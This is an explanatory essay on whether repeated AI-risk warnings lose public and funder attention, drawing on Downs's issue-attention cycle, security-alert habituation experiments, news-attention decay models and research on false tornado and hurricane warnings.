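# Public and funder attention to AI risk when warnings repeat without visible harm

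## What it means for attention to a warning to last

Public attention to a danger is the time, news space and money that people give it. Attention can differ widely from belief, as it currently does for artificial intelligence (AI). For years researchers and company heads have warned that advanced AI could do enormous harm, mostly without any such harm that the public could see. Between July 1 and July 19, 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Under 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology". Yet when pollsters ask about AI directly, majorities say that it worries them.

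If anything, the Gallup figure overstates concern about AI, because the category covers any complaint about technology and respondents could name more than one problem (the answers add up to 133%). They also named poor leadership (28%), an economic problem (28%), immigration (12%) and the environment, including climate change (1%). We can't tell from the technology figure alone whether people have tired of warnings about AI, never took them seriously, or take them seriously but care more about prices.

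People who work on AI risk use the phrase to mean serious harm from advanced AI systems, up to humans losing control of those systems or dying out. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries her may be thinking of her job or of faked videos. So even if most people say they worry about AI, most may not be worried about the harms the warnings describe.

### Attention, concern, salience and money

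Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in *Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”*, distinguish opinion from attention. Opinion is the beliefs, attitudes and preferences that a person brings to an issue. Attention is the priority she gives that issue relative to others, as shown by the time and energy she spends thinking about it. A person can hold a firm opinion for decades while rarely thinking about the issue.

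Researchers measure attention by what people search for, what they read, and how much space editors give a subject. The usual method is to count news stories. For *Searching for Solutions that Stick*, a master's project at Duke University, Hantel (2012) coded 444 articles from six American news outlets to track interest in remedies for climate change. News counts are convenient, but they measure editors' attention more directly than readers'. In a review of research on media and policy, Wolfe and colleagues complain that earlier policy scholars often assumed the two match.

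Concern is the share of people who say they are worried when a pollster names the issue. A respondent can say she is worried about many issues at once. Salience is how readily people name an issue unprompted, or how high they rank it against others, so issues compete for it. Gallup's open question is the standard measure of salience. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, used answers to it from seventy-nine polls taken between 1935 and 1981. They warn that war and the economy dominate the answers so much that people may not mention lesser issues that interest them.

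The Second World War gives the clearest example of how salience can fall while concern does not. From 1942 to 1945 Gallup frequently changed its wording to ask for the most important problem "other than winning the war". Without those words nearly everyone would presumably have answered "the war", and a later reader of the series might conclude that Americans had stopped caring about everything else. A milder version happened in 2026. The share naming immigration fell from 20% in February to 9% in June while the share naming some economic problem rose from 25% to 36%, which could have happened without anyone changing their mind about immigration.

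Money is the fourth measure, and it may matter most for a small cause, since donations pay for the people who keep issuing the warnings. But it lags behind attention, because a three-year grant keeps paying out after the donor has lost interest. Peters and Hogwood rejected government budgets as a sign of political attention for a related reason. Spending often grows because more people become entitled to a benefit, without any new interest from politicians.

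Attention to a warning can last in two senses. It may stay high after a single event raises it, or the tenth warning may get as much attention as the first. An issue could have one without the other.

### Downs's cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how attention fades. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that the American public rarely focuses on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is grave and continues. A problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent briefly, and then fades from public attention, still largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

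1. *The pre-problem stage.* Something bad is going on and some experts may be alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse at this point than by the time the public took an interest.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events wake people up; his example was the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. The public is frightened and, at the same time, confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
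3. *Realizing the cost.* People slowly see that a solution would take a great deal of money and some real sacrifice, partly because the problem grows out of arrangements they benefit from. Smog comes from cars that millions of people like to drive.
4. *Gradual decline.* Some people get discouraged. Others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others are simply bored. Most feel a mixture. By now a newer issue has usually reached its own moment of alarmed discovery.
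5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

After public attention fades, the offices and programmes that the government founded at the height of alarm mostly carry on. Downs pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, which was still running programmes in 1972 although poverty had faded as a central public issue. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention and effort, on average, than those the public had yet to discover.

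Not every problem goes through this cycle. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, lists his three traits of an issue likely to fade from attention. First, only a minority suffers from the problem, usually under 15% of the population. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. For example, interest in the causes of the riots fell sharply when television networks stopped showing riots every night.

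Downs was writing about harms already under way, so his five stages only partly fit a warning about the future. Poverty, for example, continued throughout the cycle whether or not the public paid attention. Hantel ran into this difficulty with climate change, because its worst effects fall on later generations and Downs considered only people already suffering. Severe AI risk is a more extreme case, with no present victims and, if the warnings are right, potentially everyone as a future one. Downs's point about benefits carries over more easily, since many people already use and profit from AI. But the five stages don't cover the possibility, peculiar to warnings, that the warning will seem to have been wrong.

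Peters and Hogwood noted that Downs had based the cycle on his own perception, without measurements, so they tested it on the American federal government. They logged 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the government created, abolished or replaced an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade, but activity was much more concentrated in some areas than in others. The peak decade accounted for 67% of all environmental activity but only 29% of activity on natural resources, which had an earlier and nearly as large peak in the 1930s.

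They also found support for Downs's claim about the aftermath. In the five areas where they made the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Some of that increase probably comes from the unequal lengths of their periods, since their "1930s" cover less than seven years of data and their "1970s" more than twelve. Still, the gap in welfare policy is too large for this difference to explain.

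Reorganising a federal bureau is an odd proxy for public attention, so Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in reorganisation with the peaks in public salience in Gallup polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, both peaked in the same decade. In four, government activity peaked a decade later, and in social welfare it peaked a decade earlier. The agreement is loose and the data are very coarse, but they fit the idea that institutions follow public interest after a delay and then outlast it. They don't show how many weeks a headline holds attention, or why interest went away.

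Peters and Hogwood made one exception that is relevant to warnings. They did not expect an issue to fade as Downs described when a crisis outside politics, such as the Second World War, drove attention to it. Other critics object that Downs's model has too many stages, ignores how linked issues raise or suppress attention to each other, and underestimates how new institutions can sustain attention. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around*, an article on gun control, lists another way for attention to collapse, in which policymakers respond superficially and the public moves on.

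### Four explanations of decline

Downs lists boredom and newer issues together in his fourth stage as reasons attention declines. To tell whether people lose interest in a warning because it is repeated, we need to separate these two explanations and consider two others.

Habituation means responding less to something because it has been repeated, regardless of whether one believes it. Someone who lives by a railway stops noticing the trains but still knows they are there. Similarly, a habituated reader skips the latest article on AI risk but still agrees with it if asked.

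In the false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, people who remember a false alarm respond less to the next warning because they believe it less. A false alarm is a warning that an event will happen by a stated time or at a stated place, when the event then doesn't happen. Strictly, a conditional warning such as "if AI systems reach a certain capability, they will be dangerous" cannot fail until somebody builds such a system. But listeners may still count every year without disaster as a failed prediction.

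Competition can reduce attention to a warning without any change in the audience, because other topics take up limited news space and people's limited time. A stronger version of this idea is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, on which more worry about one risk leaves less for others, so a war or a recession would lower concern about AI as well as attention to it.

Learning from uneventful experience is the process most easily confused with the false-alarm effect. Psychologists have found that people give a rare event more weight when they are told the odds than when they learn them from many trials, a difference known as the description–experience gap. In most of those trials, the event doesn't happen. Someone who has lived on a flood plain for twenty years without a flood may come to feel safe there even if nobody ever warned her of one and she has not lost trust in any forecaster.

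These explanations come apart when something changes.

| Cause of the decline | The message changes | The messenger changes | Other news is quiet | An event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Response recovers while the new form is still new | Recovers only as far as the warning now seems fresh | No change | Recovers, then fades as reports of the event repeat |
| False-alarm effect | New wording does little; an account of the earlier miss may help | Recovers if the newcomer has a clean record | No change | Recovers, and later warnings get a better hearing |
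| Competition | Little change unless the new version beats rival stories | Little change unless the messenger is news | Recovers with no effort by anyone | Rises, but less in a busy week |
| Uneventful experience | Little change; stating the odds may help | Little change | No change | Rises most among people it touches, then wears off over quiet years |

The four explanations differ least in the events column, although events are what researchers most often have to work with. All four predict that attention should rise after a visible event, meaning a publicly reported case of the harm or of a smaller harm of the same kind. The rise alone is therefore very weak evidence of why attention had been low. The response to the next warning is better evidence. If false alarms had kept attention low, that warning should get more attention than the last one did, even after the event has left the news.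 If competition for attention was the cause, it should get more only when there is less competition.

Levels of concern also help distinguish between explanations for a decline in attention. Habituation and the plain form of competition leave beliefs unchanged, so people should still tell pollsters they are worried even as they read and search less. False alarms and quiet years should lower both concern and attention. High concern about AI with almost no salience therefore looks more like habituation or competition, but only if attention declined in the first place. In Gallup's monthly figures from January to July 2026, technology never got above 1%, so those figures show no earlier peak from which attention could have fallen.

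To separate the effect of false alarms from that of quiet years, researchers would need to compare two groups that lived through the same uneventful period, only one of which heard the warnings. If concern fell equally in both, the warnings did not add to the decline. Such groups are hard to find when newspapers cover the danger nationally. The effect of a single change is also hard to isolate, because a new messenger generally brings a new message, and an event brings both.

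Two of the reactions Downs described, discouragement and fear, fit none of the four. People who react in these ways turn away because they believe the warning but see no bearable way to act on it. More evidence of danger might well drive them further away, while a cheap and credible remedy might bring them back. Page-view counts don't distinguish them from people who are bored, so a researcher would have to ask them why they turned away.

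## Repeated computer warnings and ageing news stories

Computer security provides the cleanest evidence on whether people pay less attention to a warning simply because it is repeated. Researchers can choose who sees which alert, count how often they see it and record whether they obey, which is impossible with warnings about war or AI. Data from news websites show how quickly readers lose interest in a story, which bears on how long attention stays high after a single event.

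### How habituation works

Psychologists count a weaker response as habituation only if tired senses or muscles can't explain it. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) updated the standard description of habituation, which was then almost forty years old.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists several features of habituation. The response to a repeated stimulus falls until it levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further. Frequent repetition speeds up both the decline and the recovery. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* adds that people and animals get used to weak stimuli sooner than to strong ones, and that habituation to widely spaced stimuli builds slowly but is harder to undo.

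The response can also return without a break from the stimulus. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repetition sets off two independent processes in the nervous system: habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitisation, which strengthens it. The observed response combines the two. Novel and especially intense stimuli activate both processes, according to *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, so a sudden shock can revive the response to a dull stimulus, an effect psychologists call dishabituation. This is one reason to expect a dramatic event to revive interest in old warnings even if it taught people nothing new.

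Changing the stimulus itself can have a similar effect. The brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first meets it, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and damps the response when they match. An altered stimulus doesn't match, so the response returns. *Context-Specific Habituation*, a review by Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), found that habituation can also depend on the surroundings. When it does, an unchanged warning might get a fresh response in a new place.

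### Alerts that change their appearance

If this account is right, a warning that keeps changing its appearance should hold attention longer than a fixed one. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after the second showing of a warning and kept falling with later showings. It fell considerably less for warnings that changed their appearance.

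Early studies of this kind did not follow people from one day to the next, so they couldn't show whether attention recovered overnight. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. The participants saw 40 security warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest rotated through four versions: one with a warning symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that zoomed in. The team also showed pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

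The average number of fixations (places where people's eyes rested) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. On the fitted figures, fixations fell by about 0.76 over four showings in a day and rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of the loss. Both the brain scans and the eye tracking showed a slower decline for the changing warnings. Attention to the changing warnings did not recover any better overnight, although the team had predicted that it would.

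Looking at a warning is different from obeying it, and people don't normally view 260 images a day in a scanner, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an app store, told student volunteers that it had no connection with the research team, and asked them to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, an alert listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these four permissions.

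The analysis covers 102 students, who each saw an average of 4.74 alerts per weekday. The alert always had the same design for 55 of the students, and for the other 47 it changed each time among 16 variations, half of which were animated.

| | Fixed appearance | Changing appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 47 |
| Rejected risky apps at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Rejected risky apps after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

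In the team's fitted model, each further alert cut the odds that a student would obey by nearly 3% in the fixed group and by a little over 1% in the changing group. These small reductions add up, because the average student saw about 71 alerts. A day or more of rest raised obedience again, although this result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that rest can't lower obedience.

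Both groups began at 87%, so the animated alerts had no visible advantage before repetition set in. This counts against the objection that they were simply more eye-catching. Another worry is that 32 of the original 134 students contributed too few days to be counted, and they may well have been the most bored.

The harder problem is that nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app, so the decline may be a false-alarm effect rather than habituation. Vance and colleagues raise this objection and reply that it applied equally to both groups. I think that mostly answers it for the 21-point gap between the groups, but not for the 11-point fall among students with changing alerts, which could be disbelief, habituation or weariness with the task. The reply also leaves out that students in the fixed group ignored more alerts, so they had more chances to learn that ignoring them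 was safe. This may have widened a gap that habituation had opened.

After the last alert, the team asked the students how much the four forbidden requests concerned them. The average answer was 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though the students had approved such requests more and more often over the previous three weeks. Concern may have started even higher, since the team measured it only once, but high concern clearly didn't stop the students from approving more requests. This fits the distinction between concern and attention.

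### How many people heed warnings in ordinary use

Outside experiments, many people do obey computer warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that the Firefox and Chrome browsers send to their makers, covering more than 25 million displayed warnings. Users clicked past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures a connection to a website. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reported that users ignored Chrome's SSL warning 70% of the time.

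These figures refute the idea that everyone ignores security warnings. They are much weaker evidence against habituation, because they pool all users and all showings, and detecting habituation requires following the same person over many warnings. If most people rarely see a malware warning, nine in ten may heed it because it is rare. Akhawe and Felt seem to have had a similar idea, since they advised designers to limit the number of alerts users see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. The large difference between the two browsers' SSL warnings also suggests that something besides repetition matters a great deal, such as the warning's design or the kind of person who chooses each browser.

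Later work complicates the advice to keep warnings rare, because people can be habituated to a warning before they first see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The size of the effect depended on how similar the two looked and felt. The team attributes the effect to habituation spreading from one stimulus to another and rules out general fatigue. A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the same pattern in two field experiments and another fMRI study, and finds that warnings resist the effect better when they look or operate differently from notifications.

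Most of the experiments above come from one circle of collaborators, so a replication by independent researchers would be worth more than another by the same people. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) is the closest to this among recent work. In two laboratory experiments, anti-fraud warnings made people respond more slowly while paying by phone, with the largest effect at moderate risk. The paper concludes that well-designed warnings can keep working despite some habituation. But slower responses don't show that people would refuse a payment, and the experiments did not repeat the three-week comparison of fixed and changing alerts.

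### How fast one news story fades

Unlike a repeated computer warning, a news story is something most readers see only once, but attention to it still falls quickly. In *Novelty and Collective Attention*, Wu and Huberman (2007) measured this fall on Digg, a website where about a million users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Popular stories moved to the front page, and Wu and Huberman recorded the votes for 1,110 of these stories every minute for a day.

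Their model has two opposing forces. Each reader who likes a story may pass it on, so votes grow by some percentage every minute. Meanwhile the story gets older, and the percentage shrinks. They describe the shrinking with a novelty factor:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 × t^0.4)

Here t is the number of minutes since the story reached the front page, and r(t) is the fraction of the story's original growth rate that remains, starting from 1. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and t^0.4 means t raised to the power 0.4. Wu and Huberman chose both values of 0.4 to fit the data.

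Suppose a story has 300 votes and, without any loss of novelty, would gain 5% a minute, or 15 votes in the next minute. If it has been on the front page for an hour, t is 60, and the formula multiplies that growth rate by exp(−0.4 × 60^0.4), or about 0.13. Votes then grow by about 0.65% a minute, so the story gains about two votes instead of 15. The factor falls to 0.04 after three hours (the measured value was slightly lower, under 0.03) and to less than 0.001 after a day.

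Because the power of t is below 1, the decline is steepest at the beginning. The factor halves in the first four minutes, but from the one-hour mark it takes more than another hour to halve. Wu and Huberman give a half-life of 69 minutes, but they define it as the time by which half of the area under the curve has accumulated, and at that point r is only about 0.11. They note that the speed depends on the medium, so the 69-minute figure can't be assumed to hold for newspaper or television reports.

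It is unclear whether r measures novelty. A Digg story typically stayed on the front page for one to two hours, which is close to the half-life, and Wu and Huberman acknowledge that votes slow down partly because a story moves out of sight. *Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) reports that, on Twitter and Digg, an item's age appears to make no further difference to whether people respond after accounting for how far down the screen it has slipped. The evidence for Digg is less clear, since it covers stories only before they reached the front page. If the visibility account is right, these curves mostly reflect competition for space rather than readers tiring of stories they have seen.

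Sharing between people may also matter less than the model assumes. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011) studied peaks in hashtag use. They found that spread from user to user played a minor role and that outside factors drove most of the popularity. Attention to a warning on social media may therefore peak largely because of that day's events outside the platform.

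### What remains after the first weeks

Over longer periods, attention doesn't fall to zero. Candia and colleagues, in a 2019 article on the decay of collective memory, studied citations to scientific papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and biographies. They found that one pattern fitted all of these. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) summarises this pattern as the sum of a fast and a slow exponential decline. The fast part is communicative memory, which people keep going by talking to each other, and the slow part is cultural memory. In the version of the model in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), some of what people talk about is forgotten, and some passes into cultural memory, where it fades at its own rate.

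Candia and colleagues used yearly data, which are too coarse to track a news event. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) similarly divides daily mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths into a short-lived part and a lasting part, which it treats as constant over the 400 days it covers. The short-lived part fell below the lasting part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. The fitted curve for news implies that coverage on the first day was roughly 35 times its eventual level and fell to twice that level within two weeks.

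*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* suggests that public figures build up their lasting level of coverage during their lives, and that death adds a brief burst on top. A steady level of coverage a year after an event may therefore owe little to the event. To credit an AI incident with a lasting gain in attention, one would need to compare attention before and after it, and allow for any rise that was already under way.

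All these speeds may also be out of date. In "Accelerating dynamics of collective attention" (2019), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues argued that the public now takes up and drops topics faster than it used to. If so, a story today would fade sooner than the Digg figures from the mid-2000s suggest. The subject wouldn't necessarily get less attention, since editors can run more stories about it.

### From alerts to arguments

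A public warning about AI is usually a new story about an old danger, such as a new open letter or a researcher's resignation, rather than a repeat of the same story. The decay curves describe how attention to each story fades, but they don't predict whether attention to the next one will start from a lower peak. The alert experiments are more relevant to that question.

But people encounter warnings about AI risk much less often than students saw alerts in the app-store experiment, where the average was about 71 in three weeks. Someone who meets a serious argument about AI risk five times a year would need 14 years to see as many. She would also have months to recover between arguments, while the students had a night or a weekend. I expect habituation to be weak in her case, with some caution because widely spaced repetition has been found to produce more persistent habituation. A foundation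 employee who reads one such argument every working day would reach 71 in a little over three months. If repetition dulls anyone's response to these warnings, it should affect funders, journalists and people in the field well before the public.

The tasks also differ. An alert interrupts someone who is doing something else and requires an immediate decision. Ignoring each alert saves a few seconds, which over three weeks is a strong reason to stop reading them. An article about AI risk usually calls for no action, or only a vague one. A reader can agree with all of it and have nothing specific to do, so there is no adherence rate to compare with the 55% and 76% in the experiment.

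An argument can contain news, which an alert hardly can, but the app-store experiment gives some reason to doubt that new evidence will keep warnings about AI fresh. The permissions listed in the warnings changed from app to app in both groups, and only the design stayed the same in the fixed group. Students still obeyed the warnings less and less, presumably because many stopped reading far enough to notice which permissions were listed. A new finding under a familiar headline could go unread in the same way. Changing the warning's appearance, with a different colour or some movement, helped in the experiment, but nobody has shown that a change of typeface, spokesman or metaphor does the same for an argument.

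The spread of habituation between similar stimuli probably carries over best to AI risk, because it can affect people who haven't seen the particular warning before. People have seen many alarming headlines about technology, and someone who has learned to skip them may also skip her first serious article on AI risk if it looks similar. Survey researchers could easily mistake her for someone who has grown tired of AI warnings, even though she has hardly read any.

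## Tornado and hurricane warnings that prove false

The students in the app-store experiment may have stopped obeying alerts because ignoring them never did any harm. Storm warnings test that explanation better, because forecasters record which warnings came true, and researchers can compare places where many failed with places where few did. Weather safety professionals commonly believe that people who hear too many failed warnings will grow complacent and stop taking shelter. For this belief, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites the standard book on false alarms, *Cry Wolf* (1984) by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Breznitz drew on laboratory work, in which volunteers did not have to protect their homes or families, and the results from real storms are much less consistent.

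### Counting false alarms

The National Weather Service, the American government's forecaster, issues each tornado warning for a stated area and period. If a tornado touches down there in that time, the warning is a hit. If none does, it is a false alarm. A tornado that arrives without a warning is a miss. Forecasters judge themselves by two ratios:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

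probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, and the probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning.

Suppose a forecaster faces 170 threatening storms in a year. She gives 20 of them a 60% chance of producing a tornado, 50 a 30% chance and the other 100 a 10% chance. If her odds are right, the three groups produce 12, 15 and 10 tornadoes, or 37 in all. The number of false alarms and missed tornadoes depends on how likely a tornado must be before she issues a warning.

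| She warns if the chance is at least | Hits | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 25 | 40% | 32% |
| 30% | 27 | 43 | 10 | 61% | 73% |
| 10% | 37 | 133 | 0 | 78% | 100% |

In the middle row she issues 70 warnings and 43 of them are false alarms, so the false alarm ratio is 43/70, or 61%. If she lowers her threshold to 10%, she catches the last 10 tornadoes but also issues 90 more false alarms. The ratio gets worse because the storms she adds are always less likely to produce a tornado than the ones she already warned about. To improve both ratios at once, she would need better radar or a better understanding of storms, so that she could more accurately tell which ones are dangerous.

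The real figures are close to those in the lower half of the table. Trainor and colleagues put the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings at 74% over five years, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about seven in ten tornadoes get a warning. It adds that the Weather Service has emphasized avoiding false alarms more since 2012, and that both the false alarm ratio and the share of tornadoes with a warning have fallen since then, as one would expect if forecasters had only raised their threshold for issuing a warning. "Our skill hasn't changed", one expert said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

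A high false alarm ratio can be sensible. If being caught by a tornado is ten times as bad for a household as sheltering, it should shelter whenever the chance of being hit is above one in ten, even though almost nine in ten warnings just above that threshold would be false alarms. But sheltering takes time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. At the time, forecasters warned whole counties, so many of those people were nowhere near the storm.

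### Casualties and trust

If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should hurt more people in places where a larger share of warnings prove false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested this on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Its regression compared deaths and injuries in areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for other differences such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came.

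Simmons and Sutter found that when the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held for ratios calculated over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

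Simmons and Sutter doubted that the Weather Service could reduce casualties by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms, or more warnings to detect more tornadoes, because longer notice saved about as many people as fewer false alarms did.

This evidence is limited because nobody observed what the victims did. They may have ignored the warning, never heard it, or had nowhere to go. The Washington Times (2026) described recent interviews with people who had faced tornadoes. Most of those interviewed had paid close attention and tried to protect themselves but lacked adequate shelter. The researchers objected to blaming complacency for low rates of sheltering. If areas with many false alarms also have more people without a safe place nearby, and the regression did not fully adjust for this, lack of shelter rather than disbelief would explain some of the extra deaths.

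Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, examined the step that Simmons and Sutter had to assume. They modelled how false alarms and missed tornadoes relate to trust in the Weather Service, and how that trust relates to what people say they would do in a future tornado. Both kinds of error were associated with lower trust, and lower trust was associated with weaker intentions to respond. A forecaster who raises her threshold for issuing warnings to protect her reputation may therefore lose as much trust by missing tornadoes as she gains by reducing false alarms.

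*How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a review covering several kinds of disaster, also links trust to intentions. However, people do not always do what they intend. Trainor and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who already distrusts forecasters may be quicker to call a warning false.

### Residents who kept responding

Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina in 1996. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast, and both times the storm came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, describes a survey that she and Susan Cutter ran less than two weeks after Fran. They interviewed 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops, and found that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

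Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't mean that a false alarm made people more willing to leave. Dow reports that 76% did the same thing both times, which means 24% switched. If the two evacuation rates describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3% obeyed the order for Bertha and ignored the one for Fran.

Dow and Cutter also asked what people would do next time. Almost half said it would depend, mostly on the storm, and 21% said they would stay. Of those who would stay, 81% had already stayed for both storms, and only a few mentioned hurricanes that had missed. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role.

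She did think that officials had lost credibility. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, against 6% to 8% for the governor's office. The survey was taken only after both storms, so it is poor evidence that trust fell. But it suggests why a loss of trust in officials might not affect evacuation rates, since people could watch the storm approach on television and decide for themselves.

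Many tornado-prone counties have far worse records of false alarms than two orders in one year. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and used their postcodes to look up the previous five years of tornado warnings in their counties. On average, 87% to 88% of those warnings had been false alarms. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 0 to 100, respondents answered about 39 on average, and their answers had almost no correlation with the true ratio (about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

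The respondents also said that false alarms left them relieved and grateful, and no angrier than a warning did. About 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. These answers are weaker evidence than the comparison with county records, because people are poor judges of their future behaviour and tend to agree with statements that make them look responsible. The survey also found that 55% would look for more information before deciding whether to act, which is reasonable when a hurricane is two days away but could be fatal with a tornado.

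In one odd result, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to report taking action, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely give higher numbers to both questions and also take shelter more often. The result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to act, and Lim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found people were less likely to seek shelter if they thought false alarms were common.

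### A false-alarm effect without disbelief

Both sides often cite Trainor and colleagues, because some of their results support each. They telephoned 804 households, each within a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what people had done. As in the Southeast, residents greatly underestimated how often warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. In the fitted model, an area's actual false alarm ratio did not predict the ratio residents perceived.

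Yet the true false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour. Where it was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The ratio that people perceived made no significant difference. Trainor and colleagues called their findings the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, but urged caution about them.

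The caution is justified. Only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, and the sample had too many women, white people and over-65s. The more serious problem is that everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same county, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different false alarm ratios. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to tornadoes of the second-highest damage grade, and the model did not adjust for this difference. Where no tornado appeared, people had less reason to shelter, and the false alarm also raised the county's ratio, because the ratio included the year of the event.

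Lim and colleagues had many more counties, but most of their false-alarm ratios were close to the maximum. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which leaves little contrast for detecting an effect. Even so, the gap between the two results is hard to dismiss. If the estimate by Trainor and colleagues held across the whole range, going from no false alarms to only false alarms would cut the odds of acting by 86%. Lim and colleagues estimated that the same change would raise the odds by 34% in one pair of surveys and 76% in the other, though neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

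Across the 17 events, people acted less in counties where more warnings had failed, even though they did not think that more had failed. If this result is real, it differs from the usual cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding because they notice the false alarms. It looks more like habituation, which requires no change of belief, or like the effect of some unmeasured difference between the counties.

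### Why people miscount

Actual false alarm ratios predict so little partly because nobody tells the public what they are. According to Trainor and colleagues, the Weather Service had no official or informal way of announcing that a warning had proved false, or why. Residents have to judge from what they see, and they may not count false alarms the way forecasters do.

People can consider a warning justified even when the storm narrowly misses them. The evacuated coast of South Carolina had wind damage from storms that came ashore elsewhere, and a family that returned to find trees down would probably not have felt deceived. A tornado warning that is followed only by a violent thunderstorm is officially a false alarm, but someone sheltering from the storm may be glad of the warning. Conversely, when a tornado hits the far end of the warned area, the forecaster records a hit even though most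 residents see nothing.

People also disagree about whether a false alarm is anyone's fault. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them spoke of lies. The evidence is contradictory on whether this second group was less forgiving. They appeared to think false alarms were more common in a simple correlation, but less common in the fuller model.

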